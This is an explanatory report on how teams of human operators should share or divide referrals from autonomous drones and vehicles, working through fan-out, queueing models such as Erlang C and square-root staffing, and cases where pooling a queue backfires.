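# Sharing one queue of referrals among several operators: efficiency gains and coordination costs

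## Why machines refer cases to people, and two ways to organise the people who answer

Self-driving cars, drones and sensor networks do most of their work without a person, but few do all of it. When the software cannot settle a case, or is not permitted to, the machine passes the case to a person. Such a case is a *referral*, and the person who answers it, or who supervises the machines that send it, is an *operator*. When there are several operators and many machines, somebody has to decide who answers which referrals. The operators can work from a *shared queue*, in which any of them may take any referral, or from *divided queues*, in which each answers only for an assigned set of machines.

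Queueing theory generally predicts shorter waits when operators share one queue, because no referral waits for a busy operator while another operator is idle. But operators who share a queue take over machines they have not been watching, and two of them may work on the same case, or each may assume that a colleague has it. This trade-off matters a good deal in a *command post*, the room or network from which operators supervise machines and answer referrals, and most of all in a *surge*, when referrals arrive faster than the operators on duty can answer them.

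### One referral, from the camera to the operator

A drone patrolling a supply road might spot a shape on the verge that its image software rates 55% likely to be an abandoned trailer and 40% likely to be a vehicle with people inside. The designers have set a threshold of, say, 90%, below which the software may not act on its own classification, so the drone holds its position and sends the command post a picture, its location and the reason for the stop. Raising the threshold would send the post more referrals, many of them needless, while lowering it would let the machine make more mistakes.

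In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a rule of this kind into a simulator for drones that inspect buildings. The software continually estimates how far off a drone's satellite position may be, in steps of 0.3 metres up to 3 metres. Once the estimate passes 1 metre, a drone that is not already flying home halts its autopilot and shows a "Low GPS" notice, and an operator has to step in. Machines also refer cases when they have little doubt but lack the authority to act, as when a military drone identifies a target with near certainty but is not authorised to fire.

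*Handling time* is the time an operator spends on a case, including understanding the situation. In trial runs for their study, Xu and colleagues found that steering a drone by hand after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 33 seconds. They added 5 seconds for understanding the situation, for a total of about 38. Planning a new route for a drone took about 51 seconds.

Those 5 seconds stand for *situation awareness*, an operator's knowledge of what is happening around a machine, what it means and what will happen next. On the supply road, the operator has to see that the drone has stopped and what is in the picture, realise that the shape is where a convoy is due to pass, and foresee that the battery will run low in eight minutes. She already knows most of this if she has followed the drone all morning, but a colleague new to the case has to learn all of it.

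If her shift ends before she has decided, she transfers the case to that colleague, which is called a *handoff*. The colleague must find out again, or do without, anything she forgets to mention.

Suppose instead that two operators see the message at the same moment. *Ownership* means a clear, commonly known answer to who must decide a given case, and this case has none. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo let pairs of volunteers command the same simulated robots with no rule about who did what. The two could send a robot opposite orders, and the robot followed the last one it received. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review covering aerial and underwater vehicles, leaves open, as a design question, whether each operator should be responsible for a fleet, a mission or a task.

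*Coordination cost* covers the time and errors that arise only because several people share the work. Whetten and colleagues use a similar idea from Steiner, a researcher on group performance, in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty process. If two operators take a minute to work out which of them has the trailer, that minute is coordination cost, but the 33 seconds of steering are not, because a lone operator would need them too.

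### Four operators and 24 drones, arranged both ways

Four operators, A to D, might supervise 24 drones from one post. Under divided queues, A handles referrals from drones 1 to 6, B from drones 7 to 12, and so on. Under a shared queue, all 24 drones send their referrals to one list, and whoever is free takes the next case. Robotics researchers have compared the shared queue to a call centre.

| | Divided queues | Shared queue |
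|---|---|---|
| What each operator sees | Six drones in detail, with their routes, cameras and recent history | The open referrals of all 24 drones, and the details of one drone after opening its case |
| What each operator answers for | Every referral from those six | The cases that operator has taken |
| Drones 3 and 5 stop together | A handles one and the other waits, even if B, C and D are idle | A and B take one each |
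| An operator leaves the desk | Six drones have nobody until someone reassigns them | The other three carry on with the same list |
| A drone goes wrong without sending a referral | One known person has the duty to notice | Nobody has that duty unless the post assigns it |

The timings from Xu and colleagues allow a rough calculation for the third row. Drones 3 and 5 stop at the same moment, and for each one an operator needs 5 seconds to understand the situation and 33 to steer. Under divided queues, A finishes with Drone 3 after 38 seconds and with Drone 5 after 76. Under a shared queue, B can start on Drone 5 at once but has not been watching it. If B needs 20 seconds to understand the situation instead of 5, Drone 5 is flying again after 53 seconds, 23 seconds sooner than under divided queues. If B needs more than 43 seconds, waiting for A would be faster.

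That comparison favours the shared queue in one respect, because B happened to be idle. When all four operators are busy, any extra time B spends on an unfamiliar drone also delays the next referral, so a slow start that matters little on a quiet morning can do real harm in a surge.

### Fan-out, a measure for one operator

Designers have often begun with a simpler problem, the number of machines that one person can supervise. Researchers call this number *fan-out*. It rests on two quantities. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which Whetten and colleagues define as the time it can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is the time an operator needs to bring the robot back up to a level at which she can safely leave it again. Then:

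fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

The division gives the number of other machines the operator can serve while the first runs alone, and the 1 adds the first machine.

Xu and colleagues used a variant of this formula to choose the fleet sizes for their study. They estimated that each drone would need its operator once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.81 seconds. (The average is below 38 seconds because it includes the relaunch of recharged drones, which takes about 5 seconds.) That leaves about 238 seconds of neglect time. Dividing 238 by 24.81 and adding 1 gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues got the same figure by dividing 263 by 24.81, using the version of the formula that Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases on a robot's activity time.

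Six experienced drone pilots then supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each. The average drone covered 39.6 inspection points in the smallest fleet, 38.2 in the middle one and 32.1 in the largest. Total output still rose, from about 198 points to 382 and then 482. But the pilots kept track of their drones less well with the larger fleets. Xu and colleagues froze the simulation at set moments, hid the display and asked which drones had stopped, why, and how many would stop next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, and was 0.61 with 15. One pilot judged that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

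Six pilots are a small sample and their scores varied widely, but the drop at 10 drones is what we would expect from the arithmetic. A fan-out of 10.6 leaves the operator no idle time, and it holds only if the drones need her one after another, without overlap. Whetten and colleagues call a similar assumption in their model "a severe limitation", since operators rarely behave so regularly.

For a team, the formula doesn't show who takes which referral, or how long a drone waits when several stop together. It only gives the number of operators needed. Dividing 24 drones by 10.6 gives 2.3, so three operators should be enough and four should have time to spare. The formula also treats interaction time as a fixed property of the machine, but in a team it depends on who answers, because an operator who has watched the drone already knows things that a newcomer has to learn.

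The experiment by Whetten and colleagues gives another reason to doubt fan-out as a target. Volunteers searched a simulated site for explosives, either alone or in pairs. In the simpler version, with six robots, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, while each member of a pair kept only 2.19 active, so fan-out was lower in pairs. It was also lower in pairs in the harder version, but there the members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported less mental effort. They had spare capacity, which a post needs to absorb a surge.

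The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether that slack reduced the number of bombs each person found. Lone operators found 5 bombs on average, against 3.56 per person in the pairs. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight lone operators in that condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The site had only five buildings to search, so a second person may also have had too little to do. The pairs were married couples and friends, with a median age of 22, who presumably found it easier to work together than strangers on a night shift would.

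### Programmes that raise the question in 2026

For a long time armed forces had little reason to choose between the two arrangements, because each drone needed at least one person. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that this is still the normal model in the US military, where a trained operator directs each drone by remote control in all but the most basic tasks. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, US civil rules also prohibit anyone from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

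The Pentagon wants to leave that model behind. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in opening a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. The challenge is to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet. In the launch notice from DIU (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, set the condition that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". On 19 November 2026 the department announced that the programme had moved forward, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays its description of a single operator directing different kinds of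 vehicle across several domains. The department has promised to publish the results when the challenge ends, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the software meets Donovan's condition.

In field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of various kinds, but *GURU* reports that the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the US Air Force's acquisition office, raised a similar concern at a conference on 1 December 2026 about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that are to fly as wingmen under the control of fighter pilots. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and the Air Force has not made clear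 how many it now expects one person to manage. Trevithick adds that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during operations. Each service will need to know who is responsible for a drone during these handoffs.

Civil aviation is moving more slowly. In July 2026 Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary that develops pilotless air taxis, announced that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one person on the ground supervised three autonomous aircraft. The supervisors talked to air traffic controllers during routine flights and emergencies on simulated routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) attributes NASA's interest to growing cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. Wisk (2026) presents the exercise as support for the idea that one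 person can feasibly supervise three aircraft. The teams measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, but the company's announcement contains no figures for any of them, so it is unknown how close the supervisors came to their limit.

All these programmes state their goal as a number of machines per operator. A command post will have several operators on duty, and once each can handle more than one machine, the post has to choose between dividing the machines among them and having them share one queue of referrals.

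### The evidence available

Queueing theory gives exact predictions, but only for operators who match its assumptions. Controlled experiments compare shared and divided arrangements directly, mostly with volunteers and simulated robots. Hospitals and shops have records of real employees who moved from one arrangement to the other, though a patient or a customer is a different kind of case from a stopped drone. Research on remotely piloted aircraft covers handoffs between crews and comes closest to military work. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 adds a case in which remote support for a driverless taxi fleet came under sudden strain.

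Very little of this evidence comes from military command posts. The pilots who tested Xu and colleagues' interface inspected imaginary buildings, and Whetten and colleagues' volunteers trained at their own pace for at most half an hour. Neither group faced an enemy who could jam a radio link or deliberately set off many referrals at once.

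## What queueing theory predicts when operators share one queue

When Drones 3 and 5 stop together, a shared queue helps because a second operator happens to be free. Over a month, its value depends on how often referrals bunch together and how often another operator is free when they do. Queueing theory is the branch of mathematics used to calculate such averages. A. K. Erlang developed it early in the twentieth century to find out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed, according to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a chapter on queueing models in health care.

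Researchers now apply queueing theory to machines that request human help. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey) treats robots as the customers in a queue and operators as the servers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) similarly models the tasks that an AI system passes to human experts as a single queue served by equally fast experts.

### The standard model

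Most calculations start from a model called M/M/c. The two Ms stand for a particular kind of randomness in the arrivals and handling times, and c is the number of operators.

Referrals arrive in a Poisson process, meaning that they come one at a time and that a referral is equally likely in any minute, whatever the hour and however many have just come in. At 24 an hour, the mean gap between referrals is two and a half minutes, but about 18% of gaps last less than 30 seconds and about 14% last more than five minutes. Bunches and lulls therefore occur by chance. Green reports that the Poisson pattern fits both emergency calls to police, fire and ambulance services and unscheduled arrivals at several kinds of hospital unit well. A command post could check its own logs with a test from the same chapter, by counting the referrals in each half hour and seeing whether the variance of those counts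 is close to their mean.

In this model, handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. If the mean is 2 minutes, 63% of cases take less than that and about 5% take more than 6. The distribution is also memoryless, so a case that has already taken 5 minutes still needs another 2 on average. That is not very realistic, but it simplifies the arithmetic, because all one has to know about the post at any moment is how many referrals are in it.

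The c operators are identical. Each works on one case at a time and, when free, takes the referral that has waited longest. No referral leaves the queue before an operator takes it. The formulas describe a steady state, in which the post has run at the same rates for long enough that the averages have settled.

Two quantities sum up how busy such a post is. Write λ for the number of referrals that arrive per hour and μ for the number that one operator can finish per hour. Then:

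offered load R = λ / μ

utilisation ρ = R / c

The *offered load*, R, is the average number of operators that the referrals keep busy. If 48 referrals arrive per hour and each takes 2 minutes, they create 96 minutes of work per hour, so R = 96 / 60 = 1.6. *Utilisation* is the share of an operator's time spent on referrals. With two operators on duty, it is 1.6 / 2 = 80%.

### Why waits climb steeply near full utilisation

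Operators must be able to finish referrals faster than they arrive. Green gives the example of an emergency room where 10 patients arrive per hour and each doctor or physician assistant can treat 2 per hour. Five of them would match the average demand exactly, but the room needs at least six, because idle time can't be saved for later. An operator who has nothing to do for ten minutes can't use those minutes on the next bunch of referrals, so she needs spare capacity to work off the backlog.

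That spare capacity shrinks quickly as utilisation rises. An operator who needs 2 minutes per case can finish 30 an hour. If she receives 24 an hour, her backlog shrinks by an average of 6 cases an hour, or one every ten minutes. If she receives 28.5, it shrinks by one case every 40 minutes, and another bunch will probably arrive before she has caught up. For one operator with her own queue, the mean wait before she starts on a case is:

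mean wait = mean handling time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 2-minute cases, the average wait is 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% adds 20 minutes, which is more than the entire wait at 90%. Green calls the bend in this curve the "elbow".

The mean wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every case took exactly 2 minutes, the mean wait at 80% utilisation would be 4 minutes instead of 8, because no long case would hold up the ones behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) concludes from the same theory that AI assistance can reduce the average time people spend per task and still lengthen the average wait, because the wait depends on the whole distribution of handling times. A post that measures only its mean handling time can therefore badly misjudge how long cases wait.

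### Two operators, worked in full

Suppose two operators each receive 24 referrals an hour and need 2 minutes per case on average, so ρ = 24 / 30 = 0.8. With divided queues, the formula above for a lone operator applies to each, and the mean wait is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes.

If the two operators share one queue, it receives 48 referrals an hour. p0 is the fraction of time in which the post has no referrals, p1 is the fraction in which it has exactly one (waiting or in progress), and so on. Over a long period, the number of referrals must rise from 0 to 1 as often as it falls from 1 to 0. Referrals arrive at 48 an hour, and a single operator finishes 30 an hour when only one referral is present, so 48 × p0 = 30 × p1 and p1 = 1.6 × p0. When two referrals are present, both operators are working and finish 60 an hour, so p2 = (48 / 60) × p1 = 1.28 × p0. Each further referral multiplies the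 fraction by 0.8 again, so the fractions for two or more referrals add up to 1.28 / (1 − 0.8) = 6.4 times p0.

The shares must sum to 1, so (1 + 1.6 + 6.4) × p0 = 1 and p0 = 1/9. Both operators are busy for 6.4/9 of the time, or 71%. Since Poisson arrivals are equally likely at any moment, 71% is also the chance that a new referral has to wait.

The *Erlang C formula* does the same sum for any number of operators. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, set it out together with the formula for the mean wait. In the notation used here:

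A = (R^c / c!) / (1 − ρ)

chance of waiting C = A / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A)

mean wait = C / (cμ − λ)

For two operators, A is 6.4, as found above, and C is 0.711. The mean wait is 0.711 / (60 − 48) hours, or about 3.6 minutes. Sharing the queue cuts the average wait by more than half, with the same people doing the same work at the same speed.

The gain comes from never leaving one operator idle while a case waits for the other. With separate queues, each operator is idle 20% of the time and has at least one case waiting 64% of the time. If the two queues run independently, one operator is therefore idle while a case waits for the other during 2 × 0.2 × 0.64 of the time, or about 26%. Sharing the queue changes when the operators are idle, but each is still busy 80% of the time.

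The chance of having to wait falls only a little, from 80% to 71%. Most of the improvement goes to the referrals that do wait, because two people are now clearing the line. Their average wait falls from 10 minutes to 5, and the share of all referrals that wait longer than ten minutes falls from 29% to 10%. The share of long waits may matter more than the mean for a drone with eight minutes of battery left.

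The same formulas give the mean wait for other levels of utilisation and for a group of four, again with 2-minute cases:

| Utilisation | One operator alone | Two sharing a queue | Four sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 min | 0.7 min | 0.2 min |
| 80% | 8.0 min | 3.6 min | 1.5 min |
| 90% | 18.0 min | 8.5 min | 3.9 min |
| 95% | 38.0 min | 18.5 min | 8.9 min |

Referrals wait about as long with two operators sharing a queue at 90% utilisation, or four at 95%, as they do with a lone operator at 80%. Sharing raises the utilisation at which waits start to climb steeply, but they still climb. With four operators at 95%, a stopped drone waits almost nine minutes on average.

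### What Smith and Whitt proved

These figures cover equal loads and small groups. Telephone engineers had long believed that combining separate systems helps in general. *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (Smith and Whitt, 1981) proved this for two basic kinds of system. The proofs were neither trivial nor already in print, as many engineers had assumed.

One of their theorems applies to systems in which referrals wait for an operator. If two groups of operators have the same mean handling time and each can keep up with its arrivals, the mean wait in the combined system is never longer than the average of the two separate mean waits, weighted by the number of referrals each group receives. This holds for groups of any size.

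Sharing a queue can shorten the average wait but lengthen the wait for some referrals. Suppose operator A receives 12 referrals an hour, operator B receives 27, and both need 2 minutes per case. With divided queues, A's referrals wait 80 seconds on average and B's wait 18 minutes. With a shared queue, all referrals wait about 88 seconds on average. Almost everyone would accept that trade, but the drones previously assigned to A wait about 8 seconds longer.

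The simpler of Smith and Whitt's two proofs compares the two arrangements on the same data. Both receive the same referrals at the same moments and the same list of handling times, assigned in the order in which cases begin. The tenth case to begin under the shared queue then begins no later than the tenth under divided queues, and the same holds for every other position in the order, because only the divided arrangement can leave an operator idle while a referral waits. This argument does not need Poisson arrivals or exponential handling times, but it does need handling times to follow the same distribution in both groups being combined. Smith and Whitt call that condition "crucial" in their abstract, since combining systems with different distributions can make performance worse.

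The other theorem concerns systems in which a customer who finds everyone busy is lost, like a telephone call that gets no line. Here too, combining two groups never increases the total number lost per hour if the mean handling times are equal. Some referrals are lost in this way. For example, a car about to merge onto a motorway cannot stop and wait for an operator, so it merges unsupervised if none is free.

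Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied the loss version of Erlang's formula to this case. They used road sensor data to reconstruct a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties, and counted how many automated cars would need a supervisor at the same time. Remote supervision required over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. That comparison overstates the benefit of sharing a queue, because one supervisor per car is the most extreme way to divide the work, and a sensible team with divided queues would also have needed far fewer people. More relevant here, they also found that pooling supervision across larger regions reduced the number of supervisors further.

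### Square-root staffing

A commander may care more about how many operators are needed to keep the wait to a given length than about how long the wait is with a fixed staff. Queueing theory has a simple rule for estimating that number, which can be derived in a few steps.

If a post had unlimited operators, every referral would get attention at once. The number of busy operators would follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is the offered load R. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation would be √R. With R = 16, the number of busy operators would average 16 and mostly lie between 12 and 20.

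A real post runs short when it needs more operators than it has. To make this suitably rare, it can staff for the average plus a margin of β standard deviations:

operators needed = R + β√R

The planner chooses β. A larger β means fewer waits and more idle operators. For β = 1, the chance of running short is about 16% under the normal curve. The real chance is higher, because referrals that find everyone busy stay in the queue and keep the operators busy for longer.

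Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, worked out the correction. Earlier theorists had studied what happens when a fixed number of servers approaches full utilisation, in which case almost every customer waits, or when a system grows at constant utilisation, in which case almost nobody does. Neither resembles a typical service. Halfin and Whitt let the system grow while they held the probability that all servers are busy at a fixed value between 0 and 1. (Erlang had already explored this territory numerically, according to *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2007).) A fixed chance of waiting turns out to require a margin that grows with the square root of the load, and for large systems that chance approaches:

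1 / (1 + β × Φ(β) / φ(β))

Here Φ(β) is the share of a standard normal distribution below β, and φ(β) is the height of its curve at β. For β = 1, Φ(β) is 0.841, φ(β) is 0.242, and the chance of waiting is about 22%.

Take four separate posts, each with an offered load of 4. With β = 1 each needs 4 + √4 = 6 operators, which makes 24 in all. If the four posts send their referrals to one shared post, the offered load is 16 and the rule gives 16 + √16 = 20 operators. By the formula for large systems, the chance of waiting is about 22% in both arrangements. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, proved that the true chance is always somewhat higher and comes down towards this limit as the load grows, so small posts should treat 22% as a floor. Erlang C gives the exact values, here with 2-minute cases:

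| Arrangement | Operators in all | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate posts | 24 | 67% | 28% | 17 seconds |
| One shared post | 20 | 80% | 26% | 8 seconds |
| One shared post, no cut in staff | 24 | 67% | 4% | under 1 second |

The shared post does slightly better with four fewer people. For referrals that cannot wait at all, the loss formula predicts that no operator would be free for 12% of them at the separate posts and 6% at the shared post with 20 operators.

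The referrals keep an average of 16 operators busy whether the posts are separate or combined, so all of the saving comes from the margin of spare operators. Combining the four posts reduces the total margin from 8 operators (2 per post) to 4, because a surge of referrals at one post often coincides with a lull at another. In general, combining n equal posts divides the total margin by √n. The percentage saving is much smaller for large posts. Four posts with an offered load of 100 each need 440 operators separately and 420 together, a saving of under 5%, compared with 17% for the smaller posts.

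The square-root rule also shows that staffing by a fixed percentage gives large systems more operators than they need. Six operators for a load of 4 is a margin of 50%. A planner who applied the same 50% to the shared post would keep all 24 operators, and only 4% of referrals would wait. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare the square-root rule with proportional and constant margins. As a system grows, a proportional margin leaves more and more servers idle, while with a constant margin almost every job ends up waiting.

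Whether 24 operators are too many depends on what the post is for. With 20 operators, the post runs at 80% utilisation instead of 67%, and on average four people are free instead of eight. A call centre would treat cutting those four operators as pure saving, but a command post may want to keep some of them for a surge.

### The assumptions behind the gain

The predictions so far assume identical operators, who can each handle any referral at the same average speed and equally well. *Operating Imperfect AI* makes the same assumption "for clarity of exposition". That is a fair reason in a mathematical paper, but it doesn't show that the operators on a particular team are alike.

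The calculations also use a handling time of 2 minutes whether or not the operator has been watching the drone, so they omit the 20 seconds that operator B might need to understand an unfamiliar one. Longer handling times raise utilisation for the whole group, and a large enough increase would cancel the gain from sharing.

These predictions assume that referrals arrive independently of one another and of the state of the queue. Gao and colleagues drop this assumption in their simulation because a robot that is already waiting for help does not normally send another request. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, drop it because tasks can arrive in batches. They study a form of remote support in which a driverless car sends its current state to a support centre and asks for help. Simulations based on that state present a pool of operators with several possible futures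 at once, so one difficult junction produces a batch of tasks. When arrivals are burstier than a Poisson process, the staffing margin has to grow faster than the square root of the load, and *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) replaces the square root with a higher power. The most extreme departure from independence occurs when a common cause stops many machines together. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which uses Erlang C staffing estimates for remote driving in the United States, warns that 19,072 remote drivers could not handle 147,000 simultaneous requests for help.

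Finally, in the model any free operator immediately takes the oldest referral, and it is always clear who owns each case. For a command post, this means that every console must be able to reach every machine, and every operator must have the training, clearance and authority to decide every case. If only two of the 20 operators in the shared post may approve a strike, the post has only two operators for referrals that need that approval.

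## When the theory itself advises against a shared queue

Smith and Whitt's proof assumes that all cases are of one kind, that operators work as fast from a shared queue as from their own, and that the same referrals arrive however long the queue is. Real command posts depart from each of these conditions, and fairly small departures can cancel the gain.

### How much extra handling time sharing can bear

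In the example with two operators who are each busy 80% of the time, sharing cut the mean wait from 8 minutes to about 3.6, assuming the handling time stayed at 2 minutes. If each case takes longer under sharing because the operator doesn't know the machine, the wait rises, both because every case ahead in the queue takes longer and because the operators have less spare time to clear the queue.

For two operators, the Erlang C formula simplifies. With T for the mean handling time:

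mean wait with a shared queue = T × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

If sharing lengthens handling by a fraction x, then T and ρ in this formula both grow by the factor 1 + x. With divided queues at ρ = 0.8, the mean wait is 4 × T, or 8 minutes, so the two arrangements are equal when

0.64 × (1 + x)³ / (1 − 0.64 × (1 + x)²) = 4

The solution is x = 0.106, so an increase of 10.6%, or 13 seconds on a 2-minute case, brings the shared wait back to 8 minutes. For the 38-second steering tasks that Xu and colleagues timed, the same increase would be 4 seconds.

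Operator B, who needed 20 seconds instead of 5 to understand an unfamiliar drone, would exceed that limit. With 15 extra seconds on every 2-minute case, the shared wait would be 9.6 minutes. If each operator still monitored half the drones, only about half of the cases would reach an operator who didn't know the drone. The average increase would then be 7.5 seconds and the wait about 5.5 minutes, so sharing would still shorten the wait.

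The tolerance depends heavily on how busy the operators are. The table again assumes 2-minute cases.

| Utilisation before sharing | Wait saved by two operators if handling stays at 2 minutes | Extra handling that cancels the saving, two operators | The same for four operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 min | 38 s (31%) | 67 s (56%) |
| 80% | 4.4 min | 13 s (11%) | 21 s (17%) |
| 90% | 9.5 min | 6 s (5%) | 10 s (8%) |
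| 95% | 19.5 min | 3 s (2.5%) | 5 s (4%) |

Near full utilisation, a simple rule gives roughly the same limits. All c operators are then busy almost all the time, so they clear the queue about c times as fast as one operator would. Write ρ′ for utilisation with the longer handling time. The mean wait is roughly T / (1 − ρ) for a lone operator and T / (c × (1 − ρ′)) for the group, ignoring the small change in T itself. The two are equal when

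1 − ρ′ = (1 − ρ) / c

Sharing therefore stops being worthwhile once extra handling has used up about (1 − 1/c) of the operators' idle time. That is half of the idle time for two operators and three quarters for four. The rule overstates the limit at low loads. At 50% utilisation, it would allow two operators a 50% increase in handling time, when the true limit is 31%.

Sharing thus saves the most minutes where it leaves the least room for extra coordination work. At 95% utilisation, it could save more than 19 minutes per referral, but three seconds of extra work per case wipe that out. Larger groups can absorb more extra work, but any group's queue grows without limit once that work uses up all its idle time. At 80% utilisation, this happens when handling time rises by 25%, however many operators share the queue. Separate queues without the extra work would have remained stable.

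A command post can limit the damage by having fewer cases change hands. *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) describes how the Dutch motoring association ANWB considered linking its four regional call centres. When the centres worked separately, agents answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. Passing a call to another region as soon as it had to wait raised this to 98%, but 60% of all calls then reached agents who knew the caller's region less well. When calls moved on only after 28 seconds, agents still answered 96% within 30 seconds, and only 20% of calls changed region. A command post could similarly leave each referral with the operator who has been watching the machine, and open it to the other operators shortly before the deadline.

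### Short cases stuck behind long ones

Sharing can also fail when operators work as fast as ever, if some cases are much longer than others, because variation in handling times lengthens waits. Let v be the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution in the standard model. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula then gives

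mean wait = (1 + v) / 2 × mean wait in the standard model

This formula is exact for one operator and a fair approximation for several. Merging a queue of short cases with a queue of long ones raises v, the variability in case length, which counteracts the gain from never leaving an operator idle while cases are waiting.

Van Dijk and van der Sluis give an example with two operators. One receives 50 cases an hour that take exactly 1 minute each, such as confirming that a road is clear. The other receives 5 an hour that take exactly 10 minutes each, such as guiding a damaged drone home. Each operator is busy 83% of the time. With separate queues, short cases wait 2.5 minutes on average and long ones 25, for an overall average of 4.55 minutes. With a shared queue, every case waits 6.15 minutes on average. The short cases make up 91% of the total, and their wait more than doubles because they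 now queue behind 10-minute cases.

If k is the ratio of the long handling time to the short one and both types create the same amount of work, sharing multiplies the average wait by about

(k + 1)² / 4k × ρ / (1 + ρ)

When all cases are alike, only the second factor applies, and it is always below one half. The first factor is 1.8 for k = 5 and 3.0 for k = 10. For two operators with fixed handling times, van Dijk and van der Sluis conclude that sharing always shortens the overall average for ratios up to 5, but is certain to help the short cases too only for ratios up to 3.

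Larger groups gain more from sharing, so the problem disappears once groups are large enough, but most command posts are smaller than that. In simulations at 90% utilisation with a ratio of 10, two groups of five operators had a mean wait of 1.41 minutes with separate queues and 1.76 minutes with a shared queue. The waits were equal at 20 operators per group.

A post does not have to choose between the two plain arrangements. Van Dijk and van der Sluis also simulated rules that let operators help each other under certain conditions. For the example with 1-minute and 10-minute cases, the mean waits in minutes were:

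| Rule | Short cases | Long cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared queue, in order of arrival | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Divided queues | 2.50 | 25.00 | 4.55 |
| Each operator helps the other when she has nothing of her own | 3.66 | 8.58 | 4.11 |
| Only the operator for long cases helps | 1.80 | 25.20 | 3.92 |
| Both help when idle, and the operator for long cases also switches to short ones once three are waiting | 2.24 | 10.03 | 2.95 |

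In a follow-up, *Pooling is not the answer*, van Dijk and van der Sluis (2009) tested the even simpler remedy of keeping a single shared queue but giving short cases priority. With two operators at 90% utilisation, this cut the mean wait from 11.5 minutes to 4.6, compared with 8.2 for divided queues. The best rule they found that never interrupts a case brought the wait only slightly lower, to 4.4. Letting short cases interrupt long ones shortened waits further, but van Dijk and van der Sluis consider such interruptions generally unacceptable or impractical.

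These remedies suit a call centre better than a command post because they minimise the average wait and treat a minute's delay as equally bad for every case. The damaged drone may be the most urgent case. The remedies also require someone to know how long a case will take before an operator opens it. Whitt (1999), in *Partitioning Customers into Service Groups*, likewise assumes that a service can classify its customers on arrival. A battery warning is easy to classify, but an unidentified shape beside a road could take ten seconds or ten minutes.

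### Cases that need several kinds of work

Some referrals consist of several tasks, such as identifying an object, checking the rules and planning a new route. In *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, Mandelbaum and Reiman compare specialists, who each have a queue for one type of task, with a single flexible server that has the specialists' combined capacity and handles each case from start to finish.

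If every case goes through the same tasks in sequence, combining the specialists always shortens the average time from arrival to completion. If each case needs only one of the tasks, combining them can shorten or lengthen that time, and the possible increase has no upper limit. The increase is largest when one type of task is both rare and very long, because all other work in a combined queue waits behind a task that a separate specialist could handle without delaying the others.

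The model overstates the benefit of sharing on quiet days because it assumes the whole team can work on one case at once. In practice, four operators cannot steer one drone four times as fast as one operator can. Mandelbaum and Reiman point out that the advantage from this assumption shrinks as utilisation rises and disappears near 100%.

Their most surprising result, which draws on a proof by the mathematician Bramson, is that partial sharing can make delays grow without limit even when no server has more work than it can handle. They start with a long chain of tasks, each with its own specialist, and every specialist can keep up. They then merge the specialists into two servers. One does the first and last task of every case, and the other does all the tasks in between, with each case returning to the back of the queue after every step. Many short tasks get stuck behind a few long ones,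 so each server alternately sends the other too much work and leaves it idle. If the second server finished all its tasks on a case before starting the next, the system would be stable. A post that reserves the opening and final approval of every case for a senior operator has a similar structure, although Bramson's example uses extreme values that a real post is unlikely to match.

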